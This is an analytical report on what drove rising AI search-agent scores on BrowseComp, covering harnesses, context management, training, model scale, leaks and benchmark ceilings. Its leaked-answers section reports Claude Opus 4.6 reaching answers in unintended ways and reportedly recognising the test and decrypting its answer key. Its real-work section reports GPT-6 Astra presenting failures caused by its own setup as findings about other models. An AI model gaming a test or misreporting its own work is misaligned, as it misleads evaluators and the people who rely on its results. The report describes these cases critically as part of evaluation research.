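Repeated attempts help less and less because they tend to find the same pages. *Argus* (2026) therefore keeps a shared record of the evidence and sends each searcher to fill a particular gap in it. Its accuracy kept rising as searchers were added, up to 64. Running more searches within each step also has limits. *W&D* (2026) found that this always helped when an agent had only ten steps, but with 100 steps a moderate number of searches per step worked best.

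Using several agents has also raised some of the highest scores. Anthropic reports 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with one agent and 86.6% with several, a gain of 0.23 in log-odds. Claude Mythos 5 gained more, rising from 88.0% to 93.3%, or 0.64 in log-odds. Several agents also use more computation than one, so these gains may come from the extra computation rather than from the agents working together.

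### Clearing the working memory

A long search eventually fills the model's working memory, which can lower its score. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model can hold 128,000 tokens, and at least a fifth of its BrowseComp runs exceeded that limit. It scored 51.4% when the harness did nothing to handle the overflow.

The team then tried three remedies, which took effect when the memory was 80% full. The harness could summarise the search so far and start again from the summary, discard the oldest three-quarters of the searches and their results, or discard all of them. Summarising raised the score to 60.2%, with an average of 364 steps. Discarding everything raised it to 67.6%, even though the agent lost all it had found. A search that fills the memory has often followed a bad plan from the start, as *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) points out, and a clean restart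 gives the agent a second attempt. Running independent attempts in parallel was about as accurate as discarding everything, but took many more steps.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also marks Kimi K2 Thinking's 60.2% as a score achieved with context management, so part of that model's lead over the earlier Kimi K2 probably came from the harness.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the point at which such methods stop helping. They used a mild version that hides search results more than five turns old but keeps the model's own reasoning. The benefit depended on both the retriever and the model:

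| Model and retriever | Without hiding | With hiding | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, BM25 | 23.6% | 29.9% | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AgentIR-4B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentIR-4B | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, AgentIR-4B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, AgentIR-4B | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |

With a poor retriever, hiding old search results makes little difference because the memory holds too little evidence. With a good retriever and a middling model, the memory holds the evidence, but it is hard to pick out from the surrounding text. Search results made up over 85% of the text in memory but received only about a quarter of the attention in the models where the team measured it, while the model's own reasoning received about half. The strongest models can already ignore irrelevant text, so hiding old results removes useful evidence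 about as often as it removes noise. For gpt-oss-120B, it fixed about as many answers as it broke.

The benefit may also be smaller on very hard questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), combining discarding with a check of the final answer added 14 points on BrowseComp but fewer than seven on the paper's own questions, which are harder.

Many recent scores were achieved with context management, which complicates comparisons with early 2025. It added 0.43 in log-odds for the agent in *QuarkMedSearch* and 0.68 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the leading models gained as much, it would account for 20% to 30% of the rise from deep research to GPT-6 Astra. The actual share is probably lower, since Zhang's strongest models gained little and deep research may have used context management too.

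### Does a model need training before a larger budget helps?

Raising the limit on searches does little if a model gives up early. Liu and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit from 10 searches to 100, but its score rose only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The model stopped after about 14 searches on average, either because it accepted an answer too soon or because it judged that it was stuck. This suggests that long searches result from training that makes a model continue, rather than from a higher limit.

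Experiments outside web search suggest the same conclusion. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' performance on coding, tool use, database queries and a grid game before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models' advantage grew with the number of turns they could take and shrank or reversed when they had few.

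Their individual steps were no better on the whole. Faced with the same situation in a coding task, the trained model chose the better next step 47% of the time, but this rose to 67% after the researchers inserted a mistake. Recovering from mistakes matters a great deal on BrowseComp, because most leads in a long search turn out to be wrong.

But a harness can supply some of this persistence. Zeng's team told GLM-4.5 to continue after it had answered. Its tool use more than doubled and its score rose from 19% to 27%, although repeating the instruction too often made results worse. Liu's team showed Gemini 2.5 Pro how many searches it had left, which raised its score to 14.6%. When they also had it plan its search, check its answers and start again until the budget ran out, its score reached 24.6%.

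The table compares models in a plain harness and in the most elaborate one that each team tried. The first five models have no known specialised training in long web searches, though some have had general training in using tools. The last three have had the specialised training.

| Model | Plain harness | Elaborate harness | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 19.1% | 0.53 |
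| Kimi K2 | 11% | 24% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% | 24.6% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 29% | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5% | 30.0% | 1.41 |
| GLM-4.5 | 19% | 54% | 1.61 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43% | 69% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% | 0.68 |

The teams used different harnesses and mostly small samples, and Tongyi DeepResearch used GLM-4.5 to check its answers. Even so, models without specialised training gained about as much from a better harness as the others did, and the two groups' gains overlap almost completely. Specialised training is therefore not a precondition for benefiting from a better harness, but the models without it started much lower, and none scored above 30%.

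If o1 had behaved like the first five, good tools and longer searches would have raised its score from 9.9% to somewhere between 19% and 30%. In log-odds, that is between a third and three-fifths of the gap between o1 and deep research. The estimate may be too high, because these teams built their harnesses after BrowseComp came out, and the harnesses for Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B made at least 16 attempts at each question. But o1 could answer more questions without searching than R1 (2.0%) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.3%), so it might have scored higher than they did.

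## What does a larger base model add?

o1 answered one BrowseComp question in ten from memory, so it would have brought a good deal of knowledge to any search. Much of that knowledge came from pretraining. Perhaps, then, scores rose mainly because the base models improved, and reinforcement learning only taught them to use what they already had. On the film question, a model that has read more film history may guess the island from the clues. It may also understand an obituary in a minority language, and know that a fan page is a poor source for a composer's first career.

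Some earlier results support this view. More than half of the queries that *LiveBrowseComp* traced relied on information from the model's own reasoning. Even when given the supporting documents, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy ten points lower than GPT-4.1's, so models also differ in how well they read.

### GPT-4.5 without a browser

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, 25 days after deep research. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls GPT-4.5 "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet". Fortune (2025) cites outside estimates of four or five trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4.5 scored only 0.9% on BrowseComp, barely more than GPT-4o's 0.6%.

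InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 among the models that OpenAI tested without browsing. A model that cannot open a page gets no benefit from reading or judging sources well, so GPT-4.5's result does not rule out a benefit from larger base models.

EvoBrowseComp results show how much such a test can miss. Wang and colleagues ran four Qwen3.5 models, with 27 to 397 billion parameters, on its English questions. With search tools, the smallest model scored 25.0% and the largest 42.0%. Without tools, all four scored between 0.8% and 2.9%, with no clear difference by size. The contrast is sharper than it would be on BrowseComp because these questions depend on events in 2026 that the models could not have memorised.

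A browser alone might not have helped GPT-4.5 much. Li and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.6% without tools and 0.1% in a simple search harness. A good test of scale therefore needs models that have search tools and have learned to use them.

Extra pretraining seems to have made GPT-4.5 more reliable on facts than o1. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports OpenAI's hallucination rates on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions: 61.8% for GPT-4o, 44% for o1 and 37.1% for GPT-4.5. A model can also lower this rate by declining to answer. Yet without a browser, o1 got 125 BrowseComp questions right and GPT-4.5 got 11. GPT-4.5 "doesn't think before it responds", as OpenAI put it at the launch, so o1's advantage probably came from reasoning from the clues to a candidate, not from having stored more facts.

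### One recipe at several sizes

MiroMind's *MiroThinker* (2025) trained agents of three sizes with the same recipe and let all of them search. The agents first imitated successful trajectories, then learned to prefer attempts that ended in a right answer over those that ended in a wrong one, and finally went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. On BrowseComp, the agent with 8 billion parameters scored 31.1%, the 30-billion agent 41.2% and the 72-billion agent 47.1%, each averaged over three runs.

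A ninefold increase in size is 3.2 doublings, since log₂ 9 = 3.17. The score rose by 16 points, or 0.68 in log-odds, which gives about five points or 0.21 per doubling. The same calculation works for other families:

| Family | Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Doublings | Log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | BrowseComp | 3B: 3.3% | 72B: 12.0% | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| MiroThinker 1.0 | BrowseComp | 8B: 31.1% | 72B: 47.1% | 3.2 | 0.21 |
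| GLM-4.5 | BrowseComp | 106B: 21.3% | 355B: 26.4% | 1.7 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | BrowseComp | 284B: 73.2% | 1,600B: 83.4% | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| MiroThinker 1.7 | BrowseComp | 30B: 67.9% | 235B: 74.0% | 2.9 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5 | EvoBrowseComp | 27B: 25.0% | 397B: 42.0% | 3.9 | 0.20 |

The GLM and DeepSeek scores come from Steel.dev, and the newer MiroThinker's scores come from *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026). The newer MiroThinker's sizes are those of the two Qwen3 models it appears to have started from. The two sizes of gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort on BrowseComp-Plus, give a figure of about 0.14.

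Doubling a model's size therefore adds roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in log-odds, or two to seven percentage points for an agent that scores 50%. The gain may shrink as models grow. In the WebSailor family, it was 0.61 per doubling between 3 and 7 billion parameters and 0.13 between 32 and 72 billion.

These figures may understate what size adds. According to Steel.dev, WebSailor used a separate 72-billion-parameter model to summarise web pages, even for its 7-billion-parameter agent, so the small agent relied on a large model to read pages. MiroThinker's agents also used a separate model to extract information from pages. The largest MiroThinker 1.0 agent must have started from the older Qwen2.5, since Qwen3 has no model of that size. The smaller MiroThinker 1.7 agent learned some of its preferences from a stronger model, which probably narrowed the gap between it and the larger version.

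"Size" is also ambiguous, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Tongyi DeepResearch has 30.5 billion parameters but uses 3.3 billion per token, according to *CORE* (2026). Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model has the same design. The middle MiroThinker agent uses fewer parameters per token than the 8-billion one, yet it scored ten points higher.

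Model size is a weak predictor of scores across developers. On *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 23.3%, while the Korean model K-EXAONE, with 236 billion, scored 10.3%.

GPT-4.5's poor result is what we should expect if size matters about as much as it does in the open families. Outside estimates suggest that it was between 2.2 and 2.8 times as large as its predecessor. With that increase, the range in the table implies that GPT-4o's eight right answers would rise to between 9 and 12, and GPT-4.5 got 11. This agreement is weak evidence, because chance could easily move either score by several answers and the predecessor in the size estimates is GPT-4, not GPT-4o.

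### Size compared with training

The MiroMind team reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of its 30-billion-parameter agent by an average of 8 to 10 percentage points across four tests, compared with the version trained only by imitation. If the gain on BrowseComp was close to this average, it was about 0.4 in log-odds, or nearly as much as doubling the model's size twice would add.

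The team attributes its results to model size, context length and the number of interactions with tools, and calls the last of these a third dimension of scaling. The agents have a context length of 256,000 tokens and can make up to 600 tool calls per question, while earlier open agents made fewer than 100. The team reports a series of scores only for model size. The evidence on interactions compares the agent before and after reinforcement learning, which made its searches longer but may also have made them better. The team admits that some of the extra tool calls were redundant. All the main tests used the same context length, so they cannot show what a longer context adds.

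Post-training as a whole raises scores far more than a few doublings of model size. Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.6% without tools, and WebSailor, built on the same model, scored 10.5%. At the WebSailor family's rate of 0.30 in log-odds per doubling, that rise of 3.0 is equivalent to making the model about a thousand times larger. But the rise includes the benefit of search tools. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 2.8% in a simple search harness. WebSailor's score is 1.4 higher than that in log-odds, equivalent to a model about 25 times larger.

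Small agents can therefore outscore much larger general models. The 8-billion-parameter MiroThinker scored 31.1%, slightly above the 30.0% of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 7.4% in the MiroMind team's list and 14.1% in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*. In September 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, an agent with 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about 60 times larger, scored 83.4%, though AREX-2's harness allowed up to 1,500 turns per question.

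But the small agents' success depends partly on large models. MiroThinker's 8-billion-parameter agent was trained to imitate trajectories from several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, whose score it matched. An average over several tests can also hide a small agent's lower score on BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues report that DR Tulu 2, with 4 billion parameters, came within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B on average across ten tests. On BrowseComp it scored 44.6%, while Steel.dev lists the larger model at 69.0% with simple context management and 78.6% with a method that discards old material.

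### How the starting model affects training

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a stronger base model produces more of them. Suppose a model answers 2% of the training questions correctly and all the questions are equally hard. If it attempts each question eight times, about 15% of these groups of attempts will contain a success. If doubling the model's size raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3, its success rate rises to 2.7% and the share of groups with a success rises to nearly 20%. The same number of attempts then gives almost a third more groups to learn from.

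The advantage is smaller when a model already succeeds often. Starting from a 30% success rate, the same improvement raises the share of useful groups only from 94% to 97%. A larger base therefore helps training most when the questions are near the limit of the model's ability.

Testing this directly would require measuring the gain from reinforcement learning at several model sizes. The MiroMind team reports that gain only for its 30-billion-parameter agent. The WebSailor results are compatible with the idea but don't prove it. Without tools or search training, the 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models both scored 0.6%, so any difference between them was too small to see.

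A strong starting model can also leave less for training to add. Qwen3.5-35B, like DR Tulu 2's starting model, had probably already learned to use tools before *UNIBROWSE* (2026) trained it to answer search questions that involve images. Its average score rose from 43.9% to 50.6% after imitation and 54.4% after reinforcement learning, a total gain of 0.42 in log-odds. Steel.dev lists Agents-A1, another agent built on the same model, at 74.6% on BrowseComp after imitation and 75.5% after further training, compared with 61.0% for Qwen3.5-35B itself in its developer's own tests.

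### Search training before post-training

Newer models can outperform much larger older ones. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored 25.0% on the English questions, while the previous generation's Qwen3-235B scored 16.5% with the same tools and limits. Alibaba changed both pretraining and post-training between the two generations, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

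Some developers have added training for agent work to pretraining itself. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes AgentFounder, an agent with 30 billion parameters that was pretrained further on synthetic records of agents' work before any fine-tuning. It scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, and its average score across ten tests rose steadily as its developers added more of this data.

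MiroThinker 1.7 has a similar stage, called mid-training. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text consists of plans, single steps of reasoning and summaries of evidence. Many examples come from successful searches, with one step rewritten by a language model to improve it. For the film question, an example might contain the whole search up to the obituary, followed by a well-argued decision to drop the candidate. The team mixes in general text so that the model keeps its other abilities.

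The smaller MiroThinker 1.7 agent scored 67.9%, compared with 41.2% for the earlier agent of about the same size. Mid-training was only one of the changes. The team also created new questions, and the new harness lets the agent restart a failed search up to five times.

Reinforcement learning and scale therefore partly overlap as explanations for the jump. A base model can already have been trained on search trajectories, which often come from models trained with reinforcement learning. A larger model can also teach a smaller one or read pages for it. An experiment can still measure what one more training stage adds to a given model, but the result depends on what that model has already learned.

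### What OpenAI's models started from

OpenAI has not named the base models under o1, o3 or GPT-5. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI hinted GPT-4.5 might become the basis of a future reasoning model. This suggests that o1 and the early o3 did not use it.

GPT-5 probably doesn't run on a network as large as GPT-4.5's either. Steel.dev combines input and output prices into one figure per million tokens: $93.75 for GPT-4.5, $4.38 for the search version of GPT-4o and $3.44 for GPT-5. Prices also reflect hardware and profit margins, but the 27-fold difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is hard to explain if their networks are about the same size. GPT-5 could still have learned from a larger model.

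Results from two OpenAI models suggest that the base model matters. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini on the same day and tested both on BrowseComp with browsing and Python. o3 scored 49.7% and o4-mini 28.3%, a gap of 0.92 in log-odds. If each doubling in size adds 0.2, o3 would have to be about 24 times larger than o4-mini for size alone to explain the gap. OpenAI has disclosed neither the sizes nor how far the training differed, so part of the gap may have another cause.

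The size of the base model alone almost certainly did not produce the jump from o1 to deep research. At 0.3 per doubling, the highest rate in the table, a rise of 2.27 in log-odds would require a base model about 190 times larger. A rise of 1.0, the low end of the corrected estimate, would still require one about ten times larger. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at less than three times the size of GPT-4. Early o3 may still have had a better base model of ordinary size, trained on more or better text. The differences between Qwen generations suggest that such training could matter more than doubling the model's size again.

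## Do the scores measure research skill or preparation for the test?

Better training, longer searches and stronger base models should make an agent better at research. But a BrowseComp score can also rise because the agent comes across the answers, or because its developer trained it on very similar questions. Even a real skill may be too narrow to help with a market survey or a literature review.

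### Leaked answers

Some of BrowseComp's answers have appeared on the open web since OpenAI published the questions in April 2025, and an agent that searches for a question's wording may find one. According to InfoQ, the question writers had to choose answers that would not change over time, so a leaked answer does not go out of date.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported 83.97% for Claude Opus 4.6 with one agent and 86.81% with several. A month later it lowered both scores because an improved detection system had flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). It published similar corrections for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

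| Model | Newly flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | marked all as wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | reran them without the leaks; 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | marked all as wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | reran them without the leaks; 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

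The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports that Opus 4.6 recognised the test while taking it and used that knowledge to get correct answers.

These corrections are small. Even if Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged questions as wrong, Opus 4.6's score of 87 would have fallen by less than one point. OpenAI's score rose 17 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or about 214 questions. Leaks could explain that rise only if they were about twenty times as common in OpenAI's tests as the ones Anthropic newly flagged, even though OpenAI blocked more sites for the newer model.

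The true number of leaks could be higher. Anthropic's first detection system missed all the cases in the table, and for the single-agent scores the company rechecked only the best configuration. Search records also show only what an agent found while searching, so an answer memorised in training might just look like a good early guess. Opus 4.6 had little opportunity to memorise answers, since its training data from the public web ended in May 2025, a month after BrowseComp's release. Models with later cut-offs have had more. Developers could check for memorisation by testing each new model without web access. A sudden rise in scores would be suspicious but not proof, since o1 reached 9.9% that way before the questions were public.

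Leaks on the web can't explain the jump in early 2025. OpenAI scored deep research before it released the questions, so there were no copies for the agent to find. OpenAI itself had the questions, but nothing it has published suggests that it trained the agent on them.

### Practice on similar questions

As Weights & Biases confirms, OpenAI trained deep research specifically for tasks like those in BrowseComp. The training also covered long reports. OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided the training between the two, or how closely the short-answer tasks resembled BrowseComp's. OpenAI's launch post mentions only hard browsing and reasoning tasks "across a range of domains".

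OpenAI launched deep research two months before it published BrowseComp, and because it designed both, the test may resemble the agent's training. Either way, deep research had practised this type of question, while o1 had not, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows. Part of the gap between their scores therefore reflects familiarity with this type of question.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare training a model for a benchmark to teaching a high school student to the SAT, the American college admission test. The comparison fits BrowseComp only partly. A student can gain marks on a multiple-choice exam by ruling out unlikely options, but a BrowseComp agent is given no options, and the film question has 40,000 candidate titles. Practice raises the score mainly by making the agent better at finding a single thing that meets many conditions, which is a useful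 ability in itself.

Some habits, however, help only on such a test. Every BrowseComp question has a findable answer, so it always makes sense to keep searching. A real question may have no answer, or several, and a good researcher has to recognise when that is the case. A wrong answer on BrowseComp also scores no worse than a blank one, so an agent that is only 10% sure should still name its best candidate, although the same guess could do real damage in a report for a client.

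Developers can also fit the settings to the test. Anthropic turned off Opus 4.6's extended reasoning for BrowseComp because the model scored better without it, but left it on for two other search benchmarks. It then reported the best single-agent result. Someone with a new research question can't try several settings and keep the one that gives the right answer, because they don't know the answer yet.

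Deep research's 51.5% on BrowseComp is a fair measure of how well it found hidden facts, but an unreliable measure of how much its general research ability had improved. Its gains on Humanity's Last Exam and the Chinese BrowseComp-ZH were smaller, as one would expect if part of the skill was specific to this kind of question.

### Lists, tables and evidence

A more demanding test is to ask for many answers at once. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 tasks in 17 fields, each of which requires an agent to compile a complete list. An invented example is to name every feature film shot on a small island in the 1970s. The agent isn't told how many there are, so it also has to decide when to stop.

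Tests like this usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the agent listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 200 such films, and an agent lists 150, of which 135 are correct. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.675 and its F1 is 0.77.

Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 91.3% on DeepSearchQA as a single agent and 92.5% with several agents. Anthropic published these results soon after the DeepSearchQA paper came out, so it probably had little time to train for the test. The results are good evidence that the skill extends beyond questions with a single answer, though DeepSearchQA's questions have fewer linked steps than BrowseComp's. F1 also gives partial credit, so an agent that left one film out of every list of ten, and made no other mistakes, would score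 about 95% without producing a complete list.

In October 2025, eight months after the launch of deep research, *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that search agents "fundamentally lack the ability" to combine reasoning over many steps with collecting information on a large scale. The early jump therefore seems to have been mostly in finding single facts, with broad collection improving later.

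*WideSearch* consists of 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that require collecting information on a large scale. In the version run by OpenRouter (2026), a company that gives developers access to many models, the agent fills in a table and solves the task only if every cell is correct. The best result in August 2026, 84.0% from GPT-5.6 Sol, was the F1 for individual items, so the share of perfect tables must be lower. If an agent filled in each cell correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete only 36% of 50-cell tables without a mistake (0.98⁵⁰).

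Scores are far lower when an agent must also document what it finds. The search company Perplexity built WANDR, a set of 500 tasks that require an agent to find many items and give evidence for each. According to MarkTechPost's *Perplexity AI Releases WANDR*, the grader opens the pages the agent cites and checks whether they support its claims, instead of using a list of reference answers. The best system at release, one of Perplexity's own, had an F1 of 0.363 under lenient scoring and 0.133 under strict scoring. The most common failures were missing items and incomplete evidence.

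BrowseComp does not detect the second of these failures, because an agent gets full marks for the right film title even if it never confirmed the composer's first career. Someone relying on the answer would want that confirmation.

Results for smaller agents also suggest that BrowseComp covers only part of research ability. DR Tulu 2 and Tongyi DeepResearch have almost the same BrowseComp score, though the two scores come from different harnesses and may not be as close as they look. But across ten benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3, while Tongyi DeepResearch and the other earlier open agents they compared each averaged 39.6 or less.

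The most likely reason for the gap is broader training. Chen's team trained DR Tulu 2 on company filings and scientific literature as well as general web search. It scored 57.8% on a financial search test and 39.0% on a scientific research test. The average score kept rising as the team added the science and finance tasks, and some of the gains were on benchmarks outside the training domains. The team argues that the usual way of generating short-answer questions about people, places and things doesn't extend easily to other research tasks. Search skill can carry over to other tasks, but a developer who wants an agent to do many kinds of research probably has to train it on more than finding hidden facts.

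### Real work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It grades the results with the same rubrics it would apply to an employee. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp.

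Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that scored 100% on it, so at 65% a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. BrowseComp doesn't test for this kind of error, because an agent there never has to check whether its own method caused the result.

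The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that need judgement. They have improved enough that Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the set, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including those two newer ones, and again none met the standard for an employee.

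These tasks measure much besides search, so the shortfall doesn't mean the agents' search skill is illusory. A model could find every relevant source and still draw a cluttered graph. The same caution applies even more to the Remote Labor Index, which consists of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 84.3% on BrowseComp, did 8.3% of the projects as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 managed 15.8%. That is a rise of 2.0 in log-odds, nearly as large as the step from o1 to deep research, although better harnesses account for part of it. Agents have therefore been improving quickly at open-ended work too, from a much lower starting point.

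### Wrong reference answers and the ceiling

Several Claude Mythos 5 agents got the highest BrowseComp score in the earlier table, 93.3%, which means they got no credit for about 85 questions. Some of these questions probably have a wrong reference answer or a second correct answer, so even a perfect researcher would score below 100%.

The human baseline gives a hint of how many reference answers are wrong. When OpenAI's trainers believed they had solved a question, 13.6% of their answers didn't match the reference answer. If the reference answer were wrong in all of those cases, and equally often in the rest of the test, an agent that always answered correctly would score about 86%. Several models have scored higher, so most of the mismatches must have had other causes, such as mistakes by the trainers.

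The best score also roughly limits how many questions can be faulty. If Mythos 5 reached its answers legitimately, at most about 7% of the questions are faulty, not counting any where it happened to give the faulty reference answer. Chen and colleagues found 14 faulty questions, about 1%, when they built BrowseComp-Plus, though they were not auditing the whole test. The ceiling for an agent that answers every question correctly is therefore probably between 93% and 99%. A score above that ceiling would be a warning sign, because an agent can match a wrong reference answer only by repeating the question writer's mistake, by luck or by finding a leak.

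Faulty questions also distort the rate of progress. The table removes them from the count, assuming that every model gets them wrong.

| Share of faulty questions | Deep research on the rest | GPT-6 Astra on the rest | Rise in log-odds | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.5% | 91.5% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| 2% | 52.5% | 93.3% | 2.53 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 54.2% | 96.3% | 3.08 | 0.16 |

If 5% of the questions are faulty, progress since deep research was about a third faster than it appears from the raw scores. The step from o1 to deep research hardly changes, rising from 2.27 to 2.32, and its monthly pace is still more than seven times the pace since deep research.

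An audit would settle how many BrowseComp questions are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, in which human annotators and human-supervised AI agents examined the tasks and found about 30% of them broken. The share in BrowseComp must be much lower, given the scores that models have reached, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar audit of it.

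Until someone does, the test is of little use for ranking the leading models. Their scores are close together, and chance alone can shift a score at that level by about ten questions in either direction.

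## Is the evidence clearer here than in coding, computer use or mathematics?

AI systems improved at other kinds of work in the same period, and some of those cases may show the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly than BrowseComp does. Three criteria help to compare them. The jump should be large, say at least 1 in log-odds. The developer should have tested the same base model before and after training, so that a better base cannot explain the gain. Earlier scores should be available to show how much progress to expect anyway. BrowseComp's jump is large, but the benchmark has no real earlier trend, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 and deep research share a base model.

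### DeepSeek-R1-Zero in mathematics

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for such problems. The company applied GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without giving it example solutions to imitate. A reply earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format.

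On the 2024 AIME, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. That is a gain of 2.95 in log-odds, compared with 2.27 from o1 to deep research. The model had no search engine or calculator, so none of the gain came from better tools. The base model's pretraining data cannot easily explain the gain either, because the 15.6% already includes any help from that data.

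R1-Zero's replies grew longer throughout training, so it used more computation per answer. Both reply length and score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from about 33,000 to 66,000 tokens. The effects of training and test-time compute are therefore hard to separate in mathematics too. But R1-Zero learned to use the extra length from rewards alone, whereas many search agents first learned by imitating another model's long trajectories.

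R1-Zero also trained on far more attempts than the open search agents. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. That is about 50 times the estimate for a search training run of the size Ai2 describes. A mathematics attempt needs no outside service, so a developer can run as many as its processors allow.

A second group got a similar result with a smaller model. *DAPO* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B from near 0% to 50% on the same exam. Standard GRPO reached only 30%, and a series of changes to the method added the other 20 points. The largest single gain, 8 points, came from choosing questions the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. WebSailor started from a Qwen-2.5 model of the same size and reached only 10.5% on BrowseComp, even with imitation training and search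 tools. The exams differ too much for a direct comparison, but the base model's general reasoning ability was evidently not what held WebSailor back.

Not every attempt to repeat this worked. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning did not improve base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which fits the rule that a model must already succeed sometimes for reinforcement learning to help. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several small models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitating R1. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no significant improvement. Two other models improved significantly on the 2024 exam but not on the 2025 one, which suggests that they had been fitted to the older test. Only one, DeepScaleR, improved reliably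 on several tests. As with the search agent Marco, reinforcement learning often added little to a small model that had already learned by imitating a stronger one.

### SWE-bench Verified in coding

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent changes the code and succeeds if the change passes hidden tests from the original repair. Unlike BrowseComp, SWE-bench Verified had several published scores before 2025, many from models without long reasoning.

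| Date | Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 33.4% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | no | 29.8% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 40.6% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | no | 49.0% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 49.2% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | optional | 82% |

Isken (2024), in *The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now available for Cody*, gives the two Sonnet scores from 2024, and Willison (2024) gives the score for Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Both repeat Anthropic's figures. GPT-4o's score comes from Princeton University's leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified*.

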